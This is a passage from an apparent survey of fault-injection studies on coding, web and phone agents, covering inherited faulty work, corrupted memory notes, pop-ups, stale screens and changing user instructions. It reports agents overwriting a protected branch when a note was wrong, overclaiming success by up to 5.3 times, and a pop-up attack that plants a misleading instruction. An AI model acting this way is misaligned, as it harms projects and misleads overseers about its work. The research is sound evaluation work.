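Killing a process can test either the model or the harness. If the experimenter stops the test database, the model has to notice and restart it, whereas if the experimenter kills the agent's own process, the harness has to restore the run, as in Xu's trials with fixed model responses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing the faults in advance and injecting them at the moments the design is supposed to protect. It also warns against recording only whether the run passed, because that does not show when the run became unrecoverable or whether the agent missed a chance to repair it.

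### Damage present at the start

An environment is easiest to damage before the agent starts, but a random change often has no effect because the agent never touches the changed part. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by starting from successful runs of command-line tasks. Its software identified an assumption behind each run, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and made it false without changing the instructions or the grader.

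The average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.

To separate finding the change from working around it, Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it. If P is the success rate in each version, the share of the loss that this information recovers is

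ρ = (P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed).

For example, if success falls from 80% to 50% and rises to 65% when the agent knows about the change, ρ is one half. Knowing about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. Agents had often seen evidence of the change during the run but had not worked out the cause or revised their approach.

The comparison between models slightly favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once after the change. As in *AgentPerturb*, the agent starts from altered conditions, so the test measures how well it adapts to them rather than whether it notices a change.

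### Damage inherited from earlier work

Agents often continue work that they or other agents did earlier. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's earlier repairs affect its later ones. The study grouped 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, with overlapping code within each chain. Seven models worked through the chains under each of three methods for managing long transcripts.

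The repository contained the correct fixes for all earlier bugs in the reset condition, and the agent's own earlier changes, right or wrong, in the inherited condition. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the reset condition and 36.5% in the inherited condition, and all 21 combinations of model and transcript management did worse with inherited code.

The later bugs were not harder in themselves. With resets to the correct repository, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 61.2% on the first bug of a chain to 75.9% on the third. Without resets, it succeeded 62.5% of the time on the first bug, where both conditions start from the same code, but only 28.2% of the time on the third, where it worked from the inherited repository.

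Jin and colleagues attribute 48% of the later failures to the inherited code. They took 663 failures on the second and third bugs, all from the setup that kept the full transcript, and checked whether the same model fixed the same bug when it started from the correct repository. It did in 318 cases.

The evidence that inherited code does harm is consistent, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance probably accounts for some of the 318 cases. The published figures are also inconsistent. The success rates by position imply about 900 later failures, not 663. When the results are broken down by source dataset, the gaps between the two conditions are only 2.0 to 9.9 percentage points, which cannot average to the 22.4 points in the main result.

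Some of these failures also reflect missing information rather than an inability to recover. In the inherited condition, the agent started each bug in a new conversation that described only that bug. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug by writing a script that reproduced it, but left the faulty file unchanged. Its fix for the third bug then failed because the second repair was missing, which the new conversation had never mentioned. Keeping the earlier conversations, including their bug descriptions, raised average success only from 36.5% to 36.9%, so missing information is probably not the main cause of the failures.

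In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by giving the second agent the full original request. They collected 198 cases in which an earlier agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. The second agent also received the resulting files, but no transcript or warning. The same agent also attempted the task from a clean start. The table shows the results on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks.

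| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

The agents did worse when given a nearly finished solution than when given none. The median inherited solution already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Every agent inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again, although they always could have. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, in which the agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work instead of the request.

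The clearest evidence is that agents continuing inherited work were less likely to change files that the correct solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. They changed these files in 6.7% to 15.0% of runs, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start. They had often opened the files without editing them. GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other agents.

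The earlier agent's transcript could help its successor or mislead it. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tested this with models that are now old, starting them on machines where GPT-4o mini had failed a Terminal-Bench task. The damaged machine alone lowered success, adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and adding the full list of actions lowered it most. Average success was 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% from the failed runs, but the two figures may cover different tasks, because the recovery test includes only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tests the same question more cleanly by keeping the inherited repository fixed and varying only the information about the earlier work.

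### What a test suite can reveal

Coding agents usually check their work by running the project's tests. A test exposes damage only if it runs the damaged code, the damage changes the result, and the test compares that result with the right value. If a fault deletes the module that reads dates, almost every test in the booking software fails immediately. If a fault raises the fee for changing a booking from 40 dollars to 60, and the only relevant test checks that the fee is above zero, the suite still passes.

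The chains of tasks that Jin and colleagues assembled include both early and delayed detection. In one, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files that a repair required, and the test suite could not load in the next task. In another, it edited a file unrelated to the second bug. That edit later interfered with its repair of the third bug, and four previously passing tests began to fail. An agent may look for the cause of those failures in its latest change, although part of the cause is the previous task's edit.

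An agent can also conclude that no work remains because the tests pass. In one case from SWE-Residual, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the package's tests, saw them all pass and submitted the work without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which the same agent had passed from a clean start. The request contained signs of the problem that were missing from the visible tests.

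Before the agent starts, an experimenter can run the visible tests on the damaged code to see whether they expose the damage. If they fail, the agent receives an explicit signal as soon as it runs them. If they pass, the agent has to compare the code with the request to find the damage.

### Damage between two steps

When damage occurs during a run, the agent may rely on an earlier observation that is no longer true. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested this with 40 factual questions whose documents were stored as files. They replaced at least one relevant fact per question with a plausible false one, and the test software restored the true fact as soon as the agent had read the false one. The transcript still held the false version, but the agent could find the correct answer by rereading the file at any later point in the run.

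| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| True version throughout | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| File changes, no notice | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| File changes, alert naming the file | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| File changes, agent must view the difference before it answers | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

A wrong answer mostly reflects a lack of routine checking if the agent received no alert, and is harder to excuse if it did. Some of the correct answers may be remembered from training rather than recovered, because the questions concern public facts. Made-up facts, such as the fee in the booking software, would avoid this problem.

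The agents could only search and read files. A coding agent that can run the program has more ways to discover a change, and may discover it by accident.

### Corrupted notes and instruction files

Many coding agents keep notes between tasks, for example about which branches of a repository they may overwrite. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) changes one such note and keeps everything else the same. In its main example, the note wrongly lists a branch as unprotected, and the agent overwrites the branch's history against the project's rules. The paper tests GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which require the agent to stop instead of acting.

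| Relevant note | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |

The agent succeeded almost as rarely when the note was deleted as when it was wrong, so most of the drop in success came from lacking the right information. The false content mainly made the agent more dangerous. Comparing only correct and wrong notes would not have separated these two effects.

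Telling the agent to inspect the workspace helped little. On a second set of 150 tasks with a wrong note, the agent inspected the workspace in 105 runs, but only 42.0% of all runs ended correctly and 15.3% included an unsafe action. The researchers' software, StateWise, finds the notes that influenced a planned action, checks them and rewrites the wrong ones. It reached 88.7% on these tasks. On the first set it reached 93.3%, higher than the agent's score with correct notes. StateWise also asks a simulated developer questions and checks the final action, so this score does not measure the effect of repairing the note alone.

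A wrong note can also keep causing failures after the task ends. In 32 sequences of four tasks, where only the notes carried over from one task to the next, agents with a wrong note completed 1.0% of the later tasks correctly. When StateWise repaired the note during the first task, they completed 92.7% correctly.

Unlike a damaged source file, a stored note is placed in the transcript by the harness, so the agent has to doubt something it has been told as well as inspect the environment. The same applies to instruction files, which describe a project's conventions and which coding agents read before they start. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on 40 projects with instruction files that contradicted the existing code, and the agents usually followed the files. After the researchers added one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence,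 the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices. Apparently, they had noticed the code before but given the instructions priority. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) compares outdated, corrected and removed instructions on 22 maintenance tasks, so it can separate the effects of false and missing information, as the experiment with notes does.

### Checking that the experiment works

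The experimenter first has to confirm that the damage occurred. The documentation for Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, describes a command that simulates a full disk. The command only writes a marker file, so a program that doesn't check for the marker can still save files. The command that simulates running out of memory only adds a line to a log.

An agent's own logs do not reliably show whether a fault occurred. In *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, Gao (2026) ran three coding agents on files from six repositories under seven conditions, including a corrupted output file, with one run for each of the 126 combinations. The study tested whether faults can be detected from logs, not whether agents recover from them. For OpenCode, the software that interpreted the logs found no failure in any of the 24 runs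 with an operational fault. For Qoder, it found failures in all 24, but also in all six clean runs. Gao could tell what had happened because a separate program recorded the condition of each run. For a damaged file, the equivalent is to compare its contents before and after the injection without relying on the agent's tools.

The agent also needs a fair chance to discover the damage. In a repository, this depends partly on whether the experimenter commits the change. Li and colleagues left the inherited edits uncommitted, so one standard command displayed them all. If the experimenter commits the altered fee, that command shows nothing, and the agent has to read the file or search the history. Backups can make the task too easy. Bernstein's command for deleting a file leaves a copy in the same folder, where an agent can find it by listing the contents.

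The grader should run on a separate, undamaged copy of the system, because a full disk or a stopped database can make the final tests fail even if the agent's repair is correct. If the task includes restoring the database, the experimenter has to check separately that the agent restored it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes a useful control for reconstructed runs, which is that replaying a complete run has to reproduce the benchmark's original score.

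Finally, the damage has to be repairable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* checks this for coding runs by stopping a replay after each step, applying the known correct repair and running the tests again. The result depended heavily on how the researchers defined the repair. For instance, a stored patch may fail to apply because the damage changed the surrounding lines, even though an agent could still fix the file by rewriting it. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a new solution for each damaged environment. They kept a task only if the new solution passed and the old one failed, which shows that the task was still possible and that the damage mattered.

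## Changing web pages and app screens during a task

Many agents use websites and apps through the same interface as a person. Suppose the reservation agent has no tool for changing a booking and has to move it from 12 May to 14 May on the airline's website. It looks at the page, chooses the new date, presses "Confirm" and looks at the page again. An experimenter can interfere at several layers between the airline's database and what the agent sees:

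| Layer | In the reservation run | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network response | An error page appears instead of the list of flights | Recognise the failure and reload |
| Page structure | The page's code contains a hidden second "Confirm" button | Find the working button in the code |
| Visual layout | The date field moves and its text shrinks | Find the same field in the picture |
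| Overlay | A cookie notice covers the date field | Deal with the notice, then choose the date |
| Application or device state | The app closes and loses the chosen date | Find the way back and choose the date again |

Changes to structure or layout mainly test whether the agent can read the page, because the task stays the same. After a pop-up or a crash, the agent also has to resume the task at the right point.

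A change affects an agent only if it appears in the input the agent receives. Some agents receive a screenshot, some the page's HTML or a simplified list of its elements, and some both. For example, rotating the "Confirm" button on the screen doesn't affect an agent that reads only the HTML.

### Network faults through a proxy

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, so it can read and rewrite every response. A rule determines which address to disturb and when, for example on the first visit or every third visit. The method requires no change to the agent or the site, so it works on live websites that the experimenter doesn't control.

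The researchers tested three faults with agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model. For a network error, a proxy waited ten seconds and returned an error page. For a server error, it returned HTTP 500. For the third fault, it delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, so some buttons looked broken or did not work. In each case, they expected the agent to reload the page, as a person would.

The researchers also ran the network and server errors in a "fixed" condition. The name is misleading because the fault remained, and they only added an instruction to the prompt for the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error instead of going to Google.

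| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks on simulated sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks on copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks on live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The runs without a fault also went through the proxy. They succeeded about as often as runs without a proxy, so the faults caused the losses.

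On WebArena, much of the loss came from agents giving up. They took 12.6 steps on average without a fault but 3.2 after a network error, when they often ended the run by reporting that the task was impossible. The instruction to refresh raised the average to 6.4 steps and recovered about two fifths of the lost success. On REAL, the instruction made agents work three times as long after a network error, but they completed four tasks, compared with five without it. On WebVoyager, it restored almost all of the lost success. The "fixed" condition tests whether an agent can recover once told how, and the results depended heavily on the benchmark and the agent that came with it.

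The harness also affected which fault did the most damage. WebVoyager's harness sent the agent to Google when a page failed, which helped when one site returned a server error but not when the connection itself appeared to be down.

### Page structure, layout and the rules for clicking

A proxy can rewrite a page's contents, but changing how a site works is easier when the experimenter owns the site. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted each task in one clean and six altered versions, using both a screenshot and the HTML. The table shows the average share of checkpoints the models passed, so unfinished tasks can earn partial credit.

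| Version | What changed | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Page structure | Fragmented text and hidden or decoy elements in the HTML | 50% |
| Layout | Different text sizes, rotated and shifted elements | 46% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries failed at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows with varying messages interrupted the task | 43% |
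| New click rule, with notice | Some buttons needed a double click, and the page said so | 31% |
| New click rule, without notice | Some buttons needed a double click | 26% |

Human testers passed every checkpoint in all seven versions, so the tasks remained possible.

The new click rule did far more harm than any change to the page's appearance or code. Without the notice, the page looked normal, but a single click only selected a button, and the agent had to infer from the result that its usual action no longer worked. Agents averaged 91 steps in this version, compared with 62 in the clean one. Since the limit was 100, many runs probably ended while the agent was still trying. Agents also became worse at judging their own work under the new click rules, claiming up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

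In this experiment, only the failed actions and pop-ups arise during a task. The altered code, layout and click rules are present from the start, like the altered inputs in *AgentPerturb*, so they test how well an agent copes with an unusual site, not how it responds when a familiar one changes. To test that response, an experimenter could show the normal page first and the altered one on a later visit.

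### Pop-ups with consequences

A pop-up is a weak test of recovery if one click removes it and leaves everything else as it was. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, therefore made the agent's choice of button matter. (A user who changes the request also interrupts a task, but then the goal changes too.)

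D-GARA runs 152 tasks in eight real Android apps, including shopping, map and social media apps. Before each step, its software searches the text on the screen for keywords. For instance, when a map app shows at least three of four chosen words, the software displays a request for access to the phone's location. Accepting opens the phone's settings and refusing closes the app, so either way the agent has to return to the app to continue the task.

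Chen and colleagues report the ordinary success rate and a robust success rate (RSR), which covers only tasks that the agent solved without an interruption:

RSR = (tasks solved both with and without the interruption) / (tasks solved without it).

| Model | Success without interruption | Success with interruption | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
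| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The RSR probably overstates the damage from interruptions. GPT-4o solved 105 tasks without an interruption and 92 with one, but only 70 both ways, so it solved 22 tasks only when interrupted. Interruptions are unlikely to make tasks easier, so chance must have changed many results between runs. GPT-4o would probably have failed some of the 35 tasks it solved only without an interruption if it had repeated them under the same conditions.

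The clearest result is that agents did much worse when a pop-up had no easy way out. Many pop-ups had one, such as a "Close" button next to "Install now", and agents usually took it. With both buttons available, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an RSR of 96.2% and AgentCPM-GUI-8B had 82.4%. When only the longer route was available, these fell to 41.3% and 9.3%. An agent that can dismiss a pop-up may still be unable to return to its task after a detour.

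An agent can also return to the right screen but resume at the wrong step. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The crash erased the term, but GPT-4o's history still showed that it had been typed. GPT-4o reopened the app, went back to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the box now held a suggested term.

### Editing the screenshot or changing the application

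The easiest way to add a pop-up is to draw it on the screenshot before the model receives it. However, if the agent clicks the drawn "OK" button, the pop-up doesn't close, and the click goes through to whatever lies underneath. An agent that responds sensibly to the pop-up may therefore achieve nothing, or press a button it cannot see.

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches. It applied nine disturbances to each of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, for a total of 3,321 disturbed tasks. The table shows the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the strongest of the nine existing models tested. This model completed 24.2% of the clean tasks.

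| Disturbance | What it altered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Screenshot only | 10.3% |
| Picture at half its width and height | Screenshot only | 11.7% |
| 50 red stars | Screenshot only | 23.3% |
| Subtitle | Screenshot only | 22.8% |
| Another application opens | The computer | 19.3% |
| Accidental click | The computer | 22.5% |
| All windows minimised | The computer | 20.8% |
| Network blocked | The computer | 22.0% |
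| Screen locked | The computer | 10.5% |

The average over the nine disturbances is 18.1%. (The published average of 18.7% includes the clean runs.)

Some of the largest losses are hard to interpret as failures to recover. The picture shrank from 1920 × 1080 to 960 × 540 pixels while the computer kept its original resolution, so an agent that reads a position from the smaller picture will click in the wrong place unless the harness converts the coordinates. A real change in resolution would have changed the click coordinates too. Sun and colleagues observed misplaced clicks, but these may reflect the mismatch as much as any difficulty in reading the screen.

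The drawn pop-up, made with a method from a study of pop-up attacks, contained an instruction to click at given coordinates to install an extension, so the test partly measures whether agents obey misleading instructions. Agents did not have an equal chance of getting past the locked screen, because the general-purpose models had the computer's password in their prompt and the UI-TARS models did not.

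Drawing shapes or text on the screenshot is better suited to testing perception. The agent doesn't need to respond to the stars or the subtitle, so it only has to read the screen despite them, and they lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded screenshots instead of a live application, so it cannot show the consequences of a model's mistakes. The recordings cover 5,318 tasks on 392 websites and desktop applications. Of these tasks, 200 contain one of seven kinds of problem, such as a login page, an advertisement or a click that has no effect. The model proposes an action for each screenshot, then receives the next recorded screenshot whatever it proposed. If it clicks on an advertisement by mistake, the next screenshot still shows the correct continuation.

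A task counts as a success only if every action and position matches the single recorded path. By this measure, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. The normal and abnormal tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of the problems alone. GPT-4o completed none of the abnormal tasks, mainly because it could not locate elements on the screen. It chose the right action almost as often in abnormal tasks (55.1%) as in normal ones (56.3%). A static test like this can show whether a model recognises a problem and chooses the right next step, such as waiting or asking a person for help, but not whether it would return to the task, because the recording is always on the right path.

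### Ten faults in Android tasks

The AnTrap benchmark covers more layers than any of these studies. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 116 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, added 120 of their own and ran them on simulated phones. They chose ten faults after reviewing agents' runs on 600 everyday tasks on real phones. The faults fall into four layers: the state of the screen, the agent's thinking, its actions, and whole rounds of observing and acting.

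| Layer | Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average change across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A pop-up, notification or advertisement appears | 64.8% | −10.7 points |
| State | A blur or patch covers part of the screenshot | 66.1% | −4.2 |
| Thinking | The model sees the screen from three steps earlier | 66.9% | −10.2 |
| Thinking | Labels show false text, such as "Delete" for "Save" | 72.0% | −5.1 |
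| Action | A touch lands slightly off target | 69.9% | −3.1 |
| Action | A tap becomes a long press or a double tap | 67.8% | −5.4 |
| Action | A touch lands on a different button | 69.5% | −4.6 |
| Round | The phone ignores every action for one or more steps | 63.1% | −9.5 |
| Round | The phone jumps to the home screen or the list of recent apps | 63.1% | −11.6 |
| Round | The phone keeps going back to the previous screen | 61.9% | −9.1 |

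Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 74.2% of the tasks with no fault injected and 66.5% on average with one. Faults lowered the completion rates of all 16 models, by between 4.3 and 15.4 points. The completion rate for people fell only from 94.1% to 93.4% on the six faults that could apply to them.

At each step, the software has a 16% chance of injecting the fault, with at most one fault per run. It injects faults only in the first 80% of the permitted steps, then allows 15% more steps than usual to give the agent time to recover. If no fault occurs, the run starts again. Human reviewers checked that the tasks were still possible and the faults realistic, and the researchers revised the 9% that failed the check.

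What remains in the agent's history depends on the layer. After a state fault, the history keeps the altered screen, because the agent is supposed to deal with it as a real event. A thinking fault works differently:

1. The model receives a false screenshot, for example one in which "Cancel" has replaced "Confirm".
2. It reasons and acts on what it sees, perhaps writing that the page has no "Confirm" button.
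3. The harness removes the false screenshot and stores the true one in its place.
4. At the next step, the history contains the true screen together with the model's mistaken reasoning and action.

After the misleading evidence is removed, the error it caused remains in the agent's reasoning. This tests specifically whether the agent can correct its own false belief. Because the model wrote the reasoning itself, the test avoids the problem of planted text in an unfamiliar style. The agent can compare its earlier claim with the true screenshot if the harness still includes that image.

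After an action fault, the history still shows the action the agent intended, as with the altered bookings discussed earlier. The agent can tell that something else happened only from the next screenshot.

The most harmful faults mostly took the agent away from its place in the task or left it with an outdated view. Gan and colleagues conclude that agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on the longer history. But action faults may have caused only small losses simply because a touch that misses its target by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction can still land on the same button, leaving the fault dormant.

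The benchmark scores agents by Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so the scores can hide failures to recover in individual runs. A frozen phone can use up as much as a quarter of the original steps, more than the 15% the agent gets back. Some models did slightly better with a fault than without one, so differences of one or two points mean little.

Reasoning did not make the agents more robust to the faults. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1 points and the ordinary version lost 5.8. Training helped more with some faults than others. After GUI-Owl-7B was trained on tasks with pop-ups, its success rate with pop-ups rose from 43.2% to 54.2%. Training on sudden jumps to another screen raised its success rate with those jumps only from 26.3% to 29.2%.

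### Changes between observation and action

An agent always acts on a page that it saw a moment ago. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses t_c for the time when the agent observes the page and t_u for the time when its action takes effect. Between the two, the model has to interpret the page and choose an action, which can take several seconds. The page keeps running during this delay, and browsers have no standard way for an agent to pause it.

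Suppose the airline's date field resets from 14 May to 12 May just before the agent presses "Confirm". If this happens before t_c, the screenshot shows 12 May, and an agent that presses the button has misread the page or failed to check it. If it happens between t_c and t_u, the screenshot still shows 14 May, so pressing the button is reasonable and isn't evidence of how well the agent reads the page. In that case, the experiment can test only whether the harness checks the page again before it acts and whether the agent notices the wrong date afterwards.

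Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent's action goes astray when

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u),

where s_c and s_u are the states of the page at the two times.

Whether a moving button causes this mismatch depends on how the agent clicks. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates will hit whatever is now at that position, possibly without getting an error. An agent that refers to the button in the page's code will usually still hit it after it moves, and will usually get an error if it has disappeared. Referring to the button in code doesn't help if the fare beside it rises from 240 to 290 dollars, because the agent will press the intended button while relying on the old price.

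Pop-up tests usually change the screen before the agent observes it. D-GARA takes a new screenshot after its pop-up appears, and AnTrap waits one second after sending the phone to its home screen so that the next screenshot shows the result. AnTrap's fault that gives the agent an old screenshot is closer to a change made after the observation, because the agent decides from an outdated view but acts on the current screen.

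The harness can reliably make a change inside the interval by waiting for the model to return its action, altering the page, and then carrying out the action. A fixed timer is less suitable for comparing models because a fast model may act before the change and never encounter the fault, while a slower one encounters it every time. The results would then depend on speed as well as the ability to recover.

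The harness can also prevent such errors without the model's help. Jiang and colleagues built software that records changes to the page while the model is deciding and cancels the action if it finds any. To test whether the agent itself notices the wrong date, an experimenter has to switch this protection off.

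## Changing the user's instructions during a task

Suppose the reservation agent has moved the booking to 14 May, as the customer asked, and the customer then writes, "Sorry, make it 16 May." Every tool worked and the agent made no mistake, but the booking is now on the wrong date.

### Is a changed instruction a fault?

In dependability engineering terms, the booking on 14 May has become an error, but its cause is a legitimate request that nobody would want to prevent.

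Changes to the user's instructions are worth studying alongside injected faults because the experimenter can add the new instructions at a chosen step, as with any other injection. The agent also faces much the same problem as after a forced wrong action, since its history and the database both reflect a goal that no longer applies.

The results are also worth reporting separately because the agent has nothing to detect. The person entitled to change the goal tells it about the change. The correct outcome changes too, so an uninterrupted run that correctly ends with the booking on 14 May is a poor control for a run that should end on 16 May. A better control is a run in which the customer asks for 16 May from the start.

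A low score after a changed instruction is weak evidence that an agent recovers badly from errors, because the score reflects how well the agent replaces the old goal and reconciles finished work with the new one. If the instruction changes before the agent has done any work, the experiment tests only whether the agent can replace the goal.

### Additions, revisions and retractions

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides changes to the user's instructions into additions, revisions and retractions. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) defines each by how the user's new message changes the set of requirements from Φ to Φ′. An addition enlarges the set (Φ′ ⊃ Φ), a retraction shrinks it (Φ′ ⊂ Φ), and a revision replaces one requirement with another.

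Suppose the customer originally asked for 14 May and a window seat, and the agent has arranged both:

| Change | The customer writes | What happens to the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Please add a checked bag too" | It all stands, and the agent adds the bag |
| Revision | "Make it 16 May instead" | The agent has to change the flight and choose a new seat |
| Retraction | "The window seat doesn't matter after all" | It can stand, unless the seat cost extra |

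In the revised request, the customer still wants a window seat, but the seat the agent chose is on the wrong flight. Models judge such dependencies poorly when they consider one step at a time. When GPT-4o decided separately whether to keep each finished step of a travel plan, it achieved only 44% of the possible savings over starting again. Chowdhury then asked it only what kind of change the user had made and used ordinary software to work out which steps the change affected, which achieved at least 90% of the possible savings.

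Other messages interrupt the agent without changing its goal:

| Message | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | "Wait a moment before you change anything" | Stop, and later resume at the same step |
| Irrelevant interruption | "Is there a pharmacy at the airport?" | Answer and continue |
| Correction of the agent's mistake | "I said 14 May, not 15 May" | Repair the booking |
| Rejected idea | "Would 16 May be better? No, keep 14 May" | Continue |

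When a user corrects the agent's mistake, the message gives the agent evidence of the mistake, so the experiment tests whether the agent can repair a mistake but not whether it can detect one. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training an agent on pauses, progress queries and side questions as well as real changes, so that it learns which messages should alter its work. Voice agents also have to recognise acknowledgements. *IHBench* (2026) tests whether they can tell "mm-hm" from a corrected address and then resume at the right step.

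Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, offer a simple test of whether an update matters. If q is the original request, u the update and a* the correct answer, the update is necessary when

a*(q) ≠ a*(q, u).

A rejected idea fails this test, but it can still do harm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 tasks in tool calling, coding, databases and mathematics:

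| How the model received the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions that changed nothing | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a proposed change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with the same change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

The accepted change lowered performance by 5.5 points compared with an undisturbed dialogue, but by only 1.1 points compared with the clarifying questions. Most of the loss came from the extra discussion rather than the change, as with the irrelevant text that Serval added.

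### Interrupting agents on websites

Zou and colleagues tested interruptions on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They built each interruption as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original task as a different first request and a later message. Together these had the same meaning as the original, so the existing grader still applied. The researchers reviewed the results by hand.
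2. The agent carried out the first request without interruption, and the software counted its actions.
3. The software replayed that run to 60% of its length and inserted the message, and the agent continued from there.

In the matched uninterrupted runs, the agent never received the message, but the grader still scored it against the final request. The table gives the success rate with the message, followed in brackets by the rate without it. The rates come from the paper's published counts. (Two of its captions swap the outcome labels, so the figures here follow the reading that fits its success curves.)

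| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The agents clearly used the messages, especially the revisions, without which they almost always failed. But the matched runs, which omitted the messages, give only a lower bound on performance. No agent received the final request at the start, so the study does not measure how much changing the request partway through reduced success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed almost half the revised tasks, but it might have failed many of them even if it had received the final request at the start.

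The high floor for retractions suggests that many of those messages were unnecessary, although the researchers required every message to change the correct answer. An agent that keeps following a retracted requirement can still reach the correct answer.

The study also does little to test reconciliation, because its messages supply information without invalidating earlier progress. An agent may still have to correct something it has already entered. In one map task, the user gave a different starting point after the agent had begun comparing walking and driving times from central Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route.

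Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, but each message corrected the first request or added something missing from it, so the increase does not mean that interruptions help. The paper also concludes that stronger models cope better with late interruptions. This comparison is unreliable because the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which is probably a copying error.

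### Longer dialogues or outdated requirements?

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the website study lacks. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns ordinary tasks into dialogues in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, then asks for the answer without summarising them. On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the average number of replaced values rose from 0.95 to 2.24 and the average number of withdrawn requirements rose from 0.61 to 2.50.

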